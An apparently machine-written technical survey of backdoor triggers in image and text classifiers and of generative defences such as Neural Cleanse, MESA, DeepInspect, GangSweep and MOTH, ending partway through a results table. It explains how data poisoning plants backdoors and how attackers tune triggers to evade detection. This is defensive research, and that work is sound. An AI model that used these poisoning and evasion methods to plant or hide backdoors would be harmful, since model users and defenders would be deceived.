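# Generating diverse backdoor triggers with generative models for adversarial training of classifiers

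## Backdoors, triggers and adversarial training

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit", or a film review "positive" or "negative". A backdoor is a weakness that lets one fixed transformation of the input make the classifier output a chosen wrong class on most inputs. The transformation is called the trigger, and the wrong class is called the target class. A person still recognises the true class of a triggered input. Without the trigger, the classifier works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

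Many users train classifiers on public data, buy data from third parties or outsource the training. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) describe all three as opportunities for an attacker. One family of defences uses a generative model to produce samples that imitate many possible triggers, then trains the classifier on those samples with their correct classes.

### Data poisoning

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training examples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each, labelled them "speed limit" and put them in the training set. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average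 accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The same method works on text. An attacker who wants a classifier to label negative film reviews as positive inserts a meaningless token into some negative training reviews and labels them positive. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists "cf", "mn" and "bb" among the tokens that published attacks use. In both examples, the square or the token is the main feature that distinguishes the mislabelled examples from ordinary members of their class, so the model learns to associate it with the target class.

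Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it classifies as the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the latter as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $T$ applies the trigger to an input $x$ of true class $y$, and $y_t$ is the target class. The condition after the bar leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. (Without it, a ten-class model that ignored the trigger entirely would still score about 10%.) A defender wants to push the attack success rate down while clean accuracy stays where it was.

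Backdoors can be injected or natural. An attacker plants an injected backdoor by tampering with the training data or the training process, whereas a natural backdoor arises without an attacker, in a model trained normally on clean data. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 normally trained models they examined.

### What triggers do to an image

The yellow square is a patch: it covers a small area and leaves the rest of the image alone. One formula describes every trigger of this sort:

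$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the triggered one, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The pattern $\delta$ is an array of the same size as the image, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Where the mask is 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. In a patch backdoor, the mask is zero everywhere except in one small block.

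Other attacks change nearly the whole image. The Blend attack, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a faint cartoon or faint random noise into every pixel. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds faint stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave across the image.

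*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly. It applies the same smooth, randomly drawn warping field to every image, so that each output pixel is copied from a nearby point in the original. Filter attacks recolour the image with an Instagram filter, such as Gotham, which gives it a grey cast. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (DFST; Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a CycleGAN, a generative model that converts images from one collection into the style of another, and uses it to make any image look as if it had been taken at sunrise.

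A clean-label attack, such as SIG, alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Changing the label of a poisoned image, as in the stop-sign example, is called dirty-label poisoning in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), and a person who inspects the training set can spot it. The difficulty with clean-label attacks is that the model can classify a correctly labelled image from its content without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped a corner pattern on such images, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They therefore distorted each image slightly to make its content hard to classify before adding the pattern. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs to poison just 0.05% of the training set.

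The patch formula fits Turner and colleagues' corner pattern, which is an ordinary patch. It also fits Blend exactly, with the same small mask value at every pixel, and fits SIG closely enough that Tao and colleagues model it that way. It does not fit WaNet, filters or DFST, because how they change a pixel depends on the image. A warp shifts the edge of a roof but leaves clear sky unchanged, and no single pattern $\delta$ can contain the roof edges of every photograph. A filter turns a red pixel and a blue pixel at the same position in two images into different colours.

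*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor pervasive if its trigger changes nearly the whole input, usually in a way that depends on the input. It counts Blend and SIG as pervasive along with the other three. That is reasonable from a defender's point of view, because a search for a small mask fails when the mask covers the entire image, even if the formula technically holds.

### What triggers do to a text

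Text triggers come in four main kinds. Tao and colleagues illustrate them using a film review that begins "There is a fabric of complex ideas here".

A text trigger can be an inserted word, such as "cf" before "complex", or an inserted sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" at the end of a review. A model poisoned with a whole sentence may learn only part of it, so that a fragment also activates the backdoor. One published attack prevents this by adding fragments of the sentence to clean examples and keeping their correct labels.

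In the other two kinds, the attacker rewrites the text. For a writing-style trigger, a style-transfer model paraphrases the text in a particular style, so the review opens "There is a certain complex idea here". For a sentence-structure trigger, the attacker fits the text to a rare grammatical template, such as one that starts with a "when" clause, as in "When they do, there is a substance of complex ideas."

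Replacing a word fits the patch formula if each position in the sentence is treated as a pixel. Insertion needs a separate operation because it lengthens the text, which has no counterpart in images. Style and structure triggers resemble WaNet and the filters because the rewritten words depend on the original ones, so no fixed string of tokens can represent the change.

### Neural Cleanse

A defender who receives a finished model usually also has a modest set of clean examples, but does not know what the trigger looks like. Trigger inversion uses the model's outputs or gradients to search for a trigger that activates a backdoor. In the best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues built a complete defence on the patch formula. They reasoned that moving every image into a given class requires a large change to the images in a clean model, but a change no larger than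 the trigger if that class is the target of a backdoor.

The first step treats each class in turn as the possible target $y_t$ and searches for a mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set $X$ of clean images. The first term is small when the stamped images land in class $y_t$. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the procedure adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in $y_t$.

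The second step compares the sizes of the resulting triggers, one per class. Each class's score is the distance of its trigger size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The constant puts scores on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. The method flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3 and all their clean counterparts below 2, though the method also flagged 23 classes without backdoors in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people.

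The third step repairs the model. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for the small PubFig set), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one pass over this data. As a control, they ran the same training without stamped images.

| Model | Attack success before | After training on stamped images | After training on clean images only | Clean accuracy, before and after stamped training |
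|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54%, 97.69% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51%, 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50%, 97.90% |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69%, 97.38% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80%, 79.20% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40%, 78.80% |

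In the first four rows, the control shows that the stamped images remove the backdoor, which survives further training on clean images alone. The recovered triggers in these rows were also in the same place as the real ones and looked roughly like them. The last two rows come from a different attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. For those models, the search returned triggers that were much smaller than the originals and looked nothing like them. Training on these triggers removed the backdoor, but training on clean images mostly did too, so these two rows provide little evidence about whether a recovered trigger has to resemble the original.

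The experiments also showed where the method fails. On traffic sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, detection missed white squares larger than 14 × 14 because the recovered trigger was no smaller than those of the classes without a backdoor. A Blend trigger with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel has a mask total of about 205, compared with 196 for a 14 × 14 square, so it may also escape detection on images of this size unless the search finds a smaller trigger that works as well. In another test, nine white squares in different positions all led to the same target class. One run found and removed only one of them, and it took three rounds of search and repair to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.

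The mask and pattern cannot express pervasive triggers, which is a more basic problem than the triggers' size. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) make this objection to trigger inversion in general. They argue that existing methods assume a static pattern in the pixels and miss models whose trigger is an image style. Cheng and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse and two other scanners could not detect models with the sunrise backdoor.

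### Adversarial training

The repair step of Neural Cleanse is a simple case of adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the current model and labelled with their correct classes. Researchers developed adversarial training against a different weakness, adversarial examples: inputs with changes so slight that a person barely notices them, which nevertheless make the model err. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, on the training set. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that minimisation:

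$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner problem takes one input and looks for the perturbation $r$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss the most. The usual method is projected gradient descent: move $r$ a little in the direction that increases the loss, pull it back inside the limit if it has strayed out, and repeat. The outer problem then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The two alternate, so each round of perturbations aims at the model as it currently stands. (Attackers have a use for the inner problem as well. Turner and colleagues solve it to make their clean-label images hard to classify.)

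Every input here gets a perturbation of its own, which need not work on any other. A trigger has to work on many inputs at once. The nearest relative of a trigger in this literature is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single $r$ that makes the model misclassify a large share of all inputs. Training against it moves the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

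For a given model and limit $\varepsilon$, one shared perturbation can never do more damage than perturbations tailored to each input. Ordinary adversarial training would therefore take care of triggers if they stayed within the limit, but they can exceed it. A patch overwrites its few pixels completely, and a filter can shift the colour of every pixel by a visible amount.

Raising $\varepsilon$ far enough to cover such changes lowers clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of one ImageNet model. At the smallest tested $\varepsilon$ that defeated their small patch triggers, clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the normally trained model. Training against universal perturbations involves the same trade-off, as Tao and colleagues note in *DECK*. These perturbations are also added to the pixels, usually with no particular target class, so they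 don't cover warps at any reasonable size.

What a defender against backdoors needs is the same problem with a transformation in place of the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The result depends on $G$, the set of transformations the search can reach. Neural Cleanse in effect uses small masks and their patterns as $G$. If $G$ contains no warps, the model never trains on a warped image. If $G$ contains every possible transformation, the search will turn stop signs into real speed-limit signs, and training the model to label those as stop signs would ruin it. $G$ must therefore include the attacker's trigger but exclude transformations that change an image's correct label.

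### Encoders and decoders

One way to build such a set is to use an encoder and a decoder. An encoder is a network that turns an input into features, which are a smaller or more abstract array of numbers representing properties such as colour, texture and shape instead of individual pixels. A decoder turns features back into an input. If the two networks work well together, decoding an encoded photograph produces nearly the original.

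The use of this lies in what happens when somebody changes the features in between. Averaging the pixels of a frog and a horse gives a double exposure. Turner and colleagues instead averaged the numbers from which a generative model produces each picture, and got images that pass smoothly from one animal to the other. In the same way, one small and fixed change to the features can come out of the decoder as a warmer light over the whole scene, with different pixel changes in every photograph. This is the property that the patch formula lacks. Tao and colleagues write the resulting trigger as

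$$g_\theta(x) = \mathrm{Decoder}\big(\mathrm{conv}_\theta(\mathrm{Encoder}(x))\big)$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of a single convolutional layer between the two networks. This is the transformation layer. The encoder and decoder stay as they are, and the search trains only this layer, until the decoded images fool the subject model. The whole arrangement is a trigger generator, a model that turns clean inputs into triggered ones. The attacker's CycleGAN in DFST is a trigger generator too, and it has an encoder and decoder inside.

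The defender will rarely find the attacker's exact trigger, but some evidence suggests that an approximate match can be enough. When Cheng and colleagues first poisoned a model with sunrise images, it learned to respond to the purplish tint that those images share, so a simple colour filter also activated the backdoor. Feng and colleagues poison a model with one trigger and later activate the backdoor with a family of other triggers that never appeared in training. They choose these triggers so that the model's internal features for them stay close to those for the original, which suggests that similarity in features matters more than similarity in pixels.

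An attacker who controls the training can make the backdoor respond more narrowly to the intended trigger. Cheng and colleagues generated images with only the purplish tint, labelled them correctly and retrained the model, repeating this until it responded only to subtler features of the sunrise style. Nguyen and Tran found that their first warping models had learned pixel-level traces of the warp, which Neural Cleanse could detect. They added correctly labelled images with randomly altered warps, after which the backdoor responded only to the chosen warp and evaded the defence. Both methods are adversarial training used by the attacker, and both make the defender's task harder. Can a defender who does not know the trigger generate samples close enough to it to remove the backdoor through training?

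## MESA: learning a distribution of patch triggers

Neural Cleanse recovers one pattern for each class and retrains the model using the suspicious one. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, found a weakness in this approach. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier with a single 3 × 3 pixel trigger, then ran trigger inversion many times from different random starting points. The runs returned different patterns that together formed a continuous set. Many of these patterns had a higher attack success rate than the attacker's trigger. The model had generalised from one trigger to a distribution of triggers. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) credits the paper with the first discussion of this effect.

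One of the triggers that Qiao and colleagues tested was a 3×3 checkerboard. The poisoned model also responded to the inverted checkerboard, with black and white swapped, and to a range of patterns in between. A search for the trigger could end at the inverted checkerboard, which differs from the attacker's at all nine pixels, and training on it may leave the original working. They therefore propose modeling the whole distribution of working triggers, because patterns that cover all of it also cover the attacker's trigger.

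More recent work suggests that retraining with even the attacker's exact trigger may not remove a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled images that carried the original trigger. For most attacks, that trigger's success rate fell close to chance, yet other perturbations computed before retraining often still sent images to the target class. But they computed each perturbation for a single image, so the result is weaker evidence about triggers that work across many images.

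### Why an ordinary GAN does not work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into, say, pictures of faces, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. Training a GAN therefore requires real examples of what the generator should produce. A defender has no working triggers to use as examples, and even the attacker knows only one.

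The defender does have a test: stamp a pattern on some images and see how the model classifies them. Trying every pattern is out of the question, since a 3 × 3 colour patch consists of 27 numbers from 0 to 255, which allows about $10^{65}$ combinations. The max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) instead uses the test to train generators directly. It gives each pattern $\delta$ a score between 0 and 1:

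$$F(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_{y_t}(x \text{ stamped with } \delta)\,\big]$$

Here $p_{y_t}$ is the probability that the subject model assigns to the target class, averaged over clean images $x$. The score is a proxy for the attack success rate, which provides no gradient because it is a count of images.

### How the staircase works

A generator trained only to maximise $F$ could produce just one very effective pattern. MESA therefore trains several generators, each with its own threshold $\beta_i$. Generator $G_i$ is trained to cover, as evenly as possible, the set of all patterns that score above $\beta_i$. These sets are nested. For example, a pattern that scores 0.85 belongs to the sets for thresholds 0.5 and 0.8, but not to the one for 0.9.

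Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. Among all distributions confined to a given region, the uniform one has the highest entropy, so a generator covers its set evenly if it maximises entropy while staying inside. In practice, each generator minimises

$$L_i = \max\big(0,\ \beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I}(G_i(z);\, z)$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\hat{I}$ is an estimate that stands in for entropy. The first term disappears as soon as a pattern's score reaches the threshold. From then on, the generator gains nothing by making the pattern more effective, and only the second term matters, which rewards variety. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two.

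Entropy is hard to measure for outputs with many dimensions. MESA borrows an estimator from *MINE (2018)*, whose authors had used it to stop GANs from producing only a few kinds of output. It estimates the mutual information between noise and output, meaning how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Z) \ \ge\ \sup_T\ \mathbb{E}_{p(X,Z)}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(X)p(Z)}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

$T$ is a small network that receives a pattern and a noise vector. It learns to give high scores to true pairs, in which the noise produced the pattern, and low scores to mismatched ones. If the generator always produces the same pattern, true and mismatched pairs look alike and the estimate is zero. If different noise produces different patterns, $T$ can tell the pairs apart and the estimate rises. Qiao and colleagues equate this mutual information with the entropy of the output, because the noise fully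 determines the pattern. (Strictly, that holds for discrete outputs. For continuous ones the mutual information is generally infinite, so the estimate is better seen as a proxy for variety.)

The last step combines the generators. Suppose there are $N$ evenly spaced thresholds and each generator covers its set perfectly. If the set has volume $V_i$, the generator's density $p_i$ is $1/V_i$ inside it and zero outside, so $V_i\,p_i(\delta)$ is 1 for patterns in the set and 0 for the rest. Adding these up counts how many thresholds a pattern passes:

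$$F(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\, p_i(\delta)$$

With ten thresholds, a pattern that scores 0.85 passes eight of them and gets the value 0.8. The error is at most the gap between adjacent thresholds, which shrinks as the number of thresholds $N$ grows. The volumes can be calculated from the entropies, since the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the volume of its support.

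The working version is much cruder. It uses three generators, with thresholds 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the defender either picks one or samples from all three about equally. This is good enough for a defence, which needs patterns near the attacker's trigger but not their exact probabilities.

Qiao and colleagues checked the approximations by plotting the generated patterns. The outputs clustered around a few points with $\alpha = 0$ and spread so far with $\alpha = 10$ that many no longer worked. Values between 0.1 and 1 gave good results. Lower thresholds produced wider distributions, which mostly contained those from higher thresholds, as the theory requires.

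### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Qiao and colleagues tested 3 × 3 black-and-white triggers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. There are 512 such patches, and they used the 51 that remain after leaving out rotations, reflections and colour inversions. For each one, they stamped the trigger at a random position on 1% of 50,000 images and fine-tuned a classifier on all 50,000, always using the same target class. The triggers succeeded 98.7% of the time on average.

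The defence first runs MESA for every class. In all 51 models, the patterns found for the true target class had an average success rate above 94.3%, while those for other classes stayed below 5.8%. The defender then retrains the model for ten passes over 8,000 clean images, stamping generated patterns on about 1% of them and keeping the correct labels. The generators do not change during this retraining, unlike the search in full adversarial training.

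For comparison, the researchers retrained each model on a single pattern recovered with their own version of the Neural Cleanse search, and repeated this ten times per trigger. They measured the original trigger's success on 2,000 held-out images.

| Retraining on | Average success of the original trigger afterwards | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The original trigger itself | 2.4% | not given |
| MESA patterns, threshold 0.9 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
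| One recovered pattern | varied widely between runs | over 51% |

With the other thresholds, or with all three generators together, MESA still brought every trigger's success rate below 9.1% without reducing clean accuracy. The single pattern did about as well on some triggers, but on others its results varied widely between runs, so a defender could not know whether a particular repair had worked.

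The experiment shows that retraining on several patterns works better than retraining on one, but it doesn't show how much of the gain requires a learned distribution. The version with three generators drew only ten different patterns in total. The researchers also had ten patterns from the ten single searches, but they retrained on each separately and never on all ten together.

### Objections and replies

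In one of the four reviews of the paper that NeurIPS (2019) published, the reviewer objected that black-and-white patches look nothing like the colours in ordinary photographs, and that some target classes may be easier to attack than others. Qiao and colleagues replied that attackers usually choose triggers that stand out from the data, and that random colours would almost never produce an extreme case such as a solid black square. They also tested ten randomly coloured triggers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they chose the target classes at random. The average attack success rate after the defence was about 2% or lower on both datasets, compared with more than 20% after retraining on a single pattern.

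Another reviewer asked whether the defender had to know where on the image the trigger goes. The defender does not, because both the attack and the search place patterns at random positions. The same reviewer worried that the computation needed might grow with the number of possible triggers, since the experiments covered only 51. The researchers answered that only the attacker was limited to those 51 patterns, while the generators always search the full space of 27 colour values. This addresses the count of 51 but does not show how well the method would work for a patch with thousands of values. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning (2020)*, a review, points out that the paper does not report how much computation the method needs, even for the small patch.

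MESA's main limitation is that it assumes the patch size is known, and every experiment used 3 × 3 pixels. Its generators produce widely varied patches of that size, but a patch of 27 colour values cannot reproduce a warp or a colour filter. Qiao and colleagues suggest generating larger patches with a transparency value for each pixel, which would allow any shape up to a maximum size. The survey *Machine Unlearning (2024)* describes a later defence, BAERASER, that keeps MESA's search for triggers but changes how the model unlearns them.

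*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020) independently tested MESA on eight models backdoored with other kinds of trigger, and MESA did not identify the target class of any of them. The paper considers five of the models outside MESA's scope, including those with several triggers or with a trigger that needs two separate shapes. Veldanda and Garg (2020) explain in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that they could not supply the trigger's size and location to MESA's code. Requiring a location seems too strict for the model whose trigger was a Post-it note in varying positions, since MESA's own experiments randomise the position.

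For two of the remaining models, Veldanda and colleagues gave MESA the target class. MESA then cut the success rate of a sunglasses trigger from 99.98% to 1.88%, but clean accuracy dropped from 97.89% to 77.64%. In the other model, the success rate of a Gotham filter trigger fell from 90.06% to 5.58% with little loss of accuracy. Retraining the same model on images with random noise lowered the success rate to 3.28%, so this backdoor was probably easy to remove, and the result is only weak evidence that patches can remove filter backdoors.

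Veldanda and colleagues also got around the lack of samples, by waiting for an attack. Their defence runs the original model alongside a partly repaired one and sets aside inputs that the two classify differently. Once it has 200 such images, it trains a CycleGAN to turn clean images into triggered ones, then retrains both models on the generated images with correct labels. This brought attack success below 4% on all eight models but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. However, the defence needs real triggered inputs to arrive first, and in these tests they made up 20% of the incoming images.

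### DeepInspect and GangSweep

Two other defences from the same period also train generators against the subject model. Their papers call the networks GANs, but the subject model replaces the discriminator and is not trained during the search.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the case where the defender has no clean images. The method first reconstructs a substitute training set by adjusting inputs until the model assigns them confidently to each class. It then trains one generator that turns random noise and a class label into a pattern to add to the whole image. A penalty on the total size of the change keeps the pattern small, so the defender does not need to know the patch size. Retraining on substitute images with these patterns added reduced attack success on five models from 97–100% to 7.4–9.7%, and clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. With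 real clean images, attack success fell to about 3%.

DeepInspect uses one generator for all classes, which made it 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition model with 2,622 classes, although it was slower on models with 10 and 43. A later paper from the same team, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists DeepInspect's long running times on large models as its drawback. Chen and colleagues also call DeepInspect a black-box method, meaning one that needs only the model's outputs. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) disputes this because training the generator requires the model's parameters. More importantly for generating diverse triggers, DeepInspect's loss lacks MESA's entropy term, so the generator can ignore the noise and produce a single pattern per class.

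The generator in *GangSweep*, by Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), takes a clean image and produces a perturbation for it. When aimed at the target class of a backdoored model, it produced nearly the same perturbation for different images, and this perturbation resembled the trigger. For other classes, the perturbations varied from image to image. The detector therefore checks whether a perturbation made for one image also works on others.

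GangSweep's main addition is that it recovers several triggers at once. Retraining brought attack success below 1% on CIFAR-10 models whose triggers were white squares in one, two or four corners, or in either of two corners at random. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a smoother search that is less likely to stop at the first working trigger. This explanation is not entirely convincing, since the loss rewards small perturbations and does not require the generator to find every trigger. GangSweep also detected a faint logo covering the whole image, which Neural Cleanse missed at higher transparencies, but that logo was the same in every image. If the trigger were a warp or a colour filter, a perturbation made for one photograph would probably fail on the next, and GangSweep would classify the model as clean.

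## MOTH: training to increase the distance between classes

*Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu et al., 2022) introduces MOTH, a training method that tries to enlarge the smallest working trigger between every pair of classes, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. MESA, DeepInspect and GangSweep have the narrower aim of removing a backdoor that an attacker has planted. An attacker can still find triggers after MOTH training, but the triggers have to cover more of the image and are easier to notice.

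The motivation for MOTH comes from natural backdoors. In a normally trained ImageNet model, adding a patch equivalent to about 14 × 14 pixels to 224 × 224 images of turtles made the model classify over 90% of them as birds. Making the model classify dogs as cats took a larger patch, although dogs and cats look more alike. Tao and colleagues infer that the model separates turtles from birds by some superficial feature, and that better training could move the two classes much further apart.

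MOTH deals with triggers that send one victim class to one target class. This also covers triggers that send every class to the target, since such a trigger has to work on each victim class.

### Measuring class distance

The class distance from $a$ to $b$ is the size of the smallest change that moves class $a$ into class $b$:

$$d_{a\to b} = \min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\,\|T(x)-x\|$$

Here $T$ ranges over the transformations that make the model classify images of $a$ as $b$. For patches, MOTH uses the total of the mask values, $\|m\|_1$, as the size. (The paper treats the two as interchangeable because a fixed trigger is the same for every image. Strictly, the change to a pixel also depends on what the patch covers, and only the mask total is constant.)

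To measure a distance, Tao and colleagues take 100 validation images of the victim class and run the Neural Cleanse search until it finds a trigger that moves 90% of them to the target class. They do this three times from random starting points and keep the smallest trigger. A better search might find a smaller one, so the result is an upper bound on the true distance.

The measurement is fairly stable. For one CIFAR-10 model, 100 samples of 100 images gave an average distance of 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56. Distances varied far more between pairs of classes, from 32 (cat to dog) to 92 (car to deer). They also depend on direction, as the distance from deer to car was only 61.

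### Why a perpendicular boundary helps

The word "orthogonalization" refers to a geometric argument in which each image is a point in space and the images of two classes form two clouds with a flat boundary between them. A trigger shifts a whole cloud across the boundary. Tao and colleagues argue that the shifts needed in the two directions are largest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres of the clouds.

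They present this as an intuition, and the later *DECK* paper calls it provable. For a flat boundary the calculation is short. Let $c_a$ and $c_b$ be the centres, $p$ any point on the boundary, and $n$ a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards $b$. The distances from the two centres to the boundary add up to

$$n\cdot(p-c_a) + n\cdot(c_b-p) = n\cdot(c_b-c_a) = \|c_b-c_a\|\cos\varphi$$

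where $\varphi$ is the angle between $n$ and the line joining the centres. The sum is largest when $\varphi = 0$, which makes the boundary perpendicular to that line. A tilt of 60 degrees halves it. The maximum is the distance between the centres, so classes that look alike can never be moved very far apart.

The result does not depend on the point $p$. Sliding the boundary towards $b$ enlarges the trigger from $a$ to $b$ by as much as it shrinks the trigger from $b$ to $a$, so the total can increase only if the boundary turns.

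The argument needs several assumptions that real classifiers don't meet exactly:

- The boundary has to be flat, whereas the boundaries of neural networks curve.
- Each cloud has to be about equally wide in all directions. A trigger must carry 90% of the images across, not just the centre, and the extra shift this takes depends on the cloud's width in that direction.
- A trigger has to shift every image by the same amount, and its cost has to be the straight-line length of that shift. A patch overwrites pixels, and MOTH charges for the area covered. If the cost were the sum of the absolute pixel changes, for example, the best boundary would generally not be perpendicular.

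The experiments measure distances and not angles, so they test whether the training works but not whether this is the reason.

A large class distance also doesn't protect individual images. Some images in each class can still lie right next to the boundary, where a tiny perturbation made for one of them will push it across. Tao and colleagues therefore do not offer MOTH as a defence against adversarial examples. When they tested it on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 model, the model's robustness did not change.

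### The training procedure

A model with $n$ classes has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of classes, which is 90 for 10 classes and 1,806 for 43. Each trigger search usually takes several hundred optimization steps, and its result goes out of date as the model changes. Searching every pair repeatedly is therefore very slow.

MOTH works on one pair at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a pair of classes, $a$ and $b$.
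2. Search for the smallest trigger from $a$ to $b$ and the smallest from $b$ to $a$, using one loss that covers both.
3. Stamp each trigger on images of its victim class, keep the correct labels and train the model on them.
4. Record how much the two distances have changed.

Training stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

The second step trains on both directions together because training on one at a time mostly moves the boundary back and forth. When Tao and colleagues trained on one direction at a time for airplanes and deer, the distance from airplane to deer shrank for about 150 iterations while the distance from deer to airplane grew. With both directions in the same batch, both distances kept growing.

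The choice of pair matters because some pairs have little room to improve. The distance between deer and horse hardly grew during training. The distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 iterations and then stopped growing, so further training on that pair would also have been wasted.

At the start, MOTH has no record of which pairs improve, so it runs a warm-up with one search per target class for a trigger that sends images from all other classes to that target. For each source class $s$ and target $t$, it records $u_{s\to t}$, the fall in loss during the search, averaged over 10 images. A large fall means that the source class started far from the target, which suggests room for improvement. With 43 classes, the warm-up takes 43 searches instead of the 1,806 needed to search each ordered pair separately.

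After that, the score depends increasingly on measured progress. If MOTH has chosen a pair $q$ times and found distances $d^1,\dots,d^q$, its record is

$$v_{s\to t} = \sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{q-i}\,\frac{d^i-d^{i-1}}{d^{i-1}}$$

where $d^0$ is the size of the warm-up trigger. A pair that grew by 10% and then by 20% scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The final score is $(1-\alpha)u + \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 over the first 1,000 iterations after the warm-up. MOTH picks the highest-scoring pair 70% of the time and a random pair otherwise, so that one unlucky early result does not exclude a pair for good.

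MOTH also saves time by starting each search from the last trigger found for that pair of classes. This trigger typically still works on 40–60% of new images, so the search can mainly reduce its size. *FLIP* (2022) later adapted this kind of hardening to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Effect on class distance

Tao and colleagues hardened nine normally trained models on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), LISA (18 types of American traffic sign) and GTSRB (43 types of German traffic sign). Class distance grew by 119.87% on average, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The table shows five of the models. The "All pairs" version trains on every pair of classes equally, without the schedule.

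| Dataset and model | Average distance, before and after MOTH | Clean accuracy, before and after | Minutes, MOTH | Minutes, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 53.49, 109.70 | 91.52%, 90.34% | 30 | 120 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 61.14, 92.93 | 92.30%, 91.48% | 45 | 244 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 55.11, 160.65 | 95.15%, 94.49% | 173 | 530 |
| LISA, small CNN | 68.47, 178.31 | 97.30%, 96.31% | 13 | 205 |
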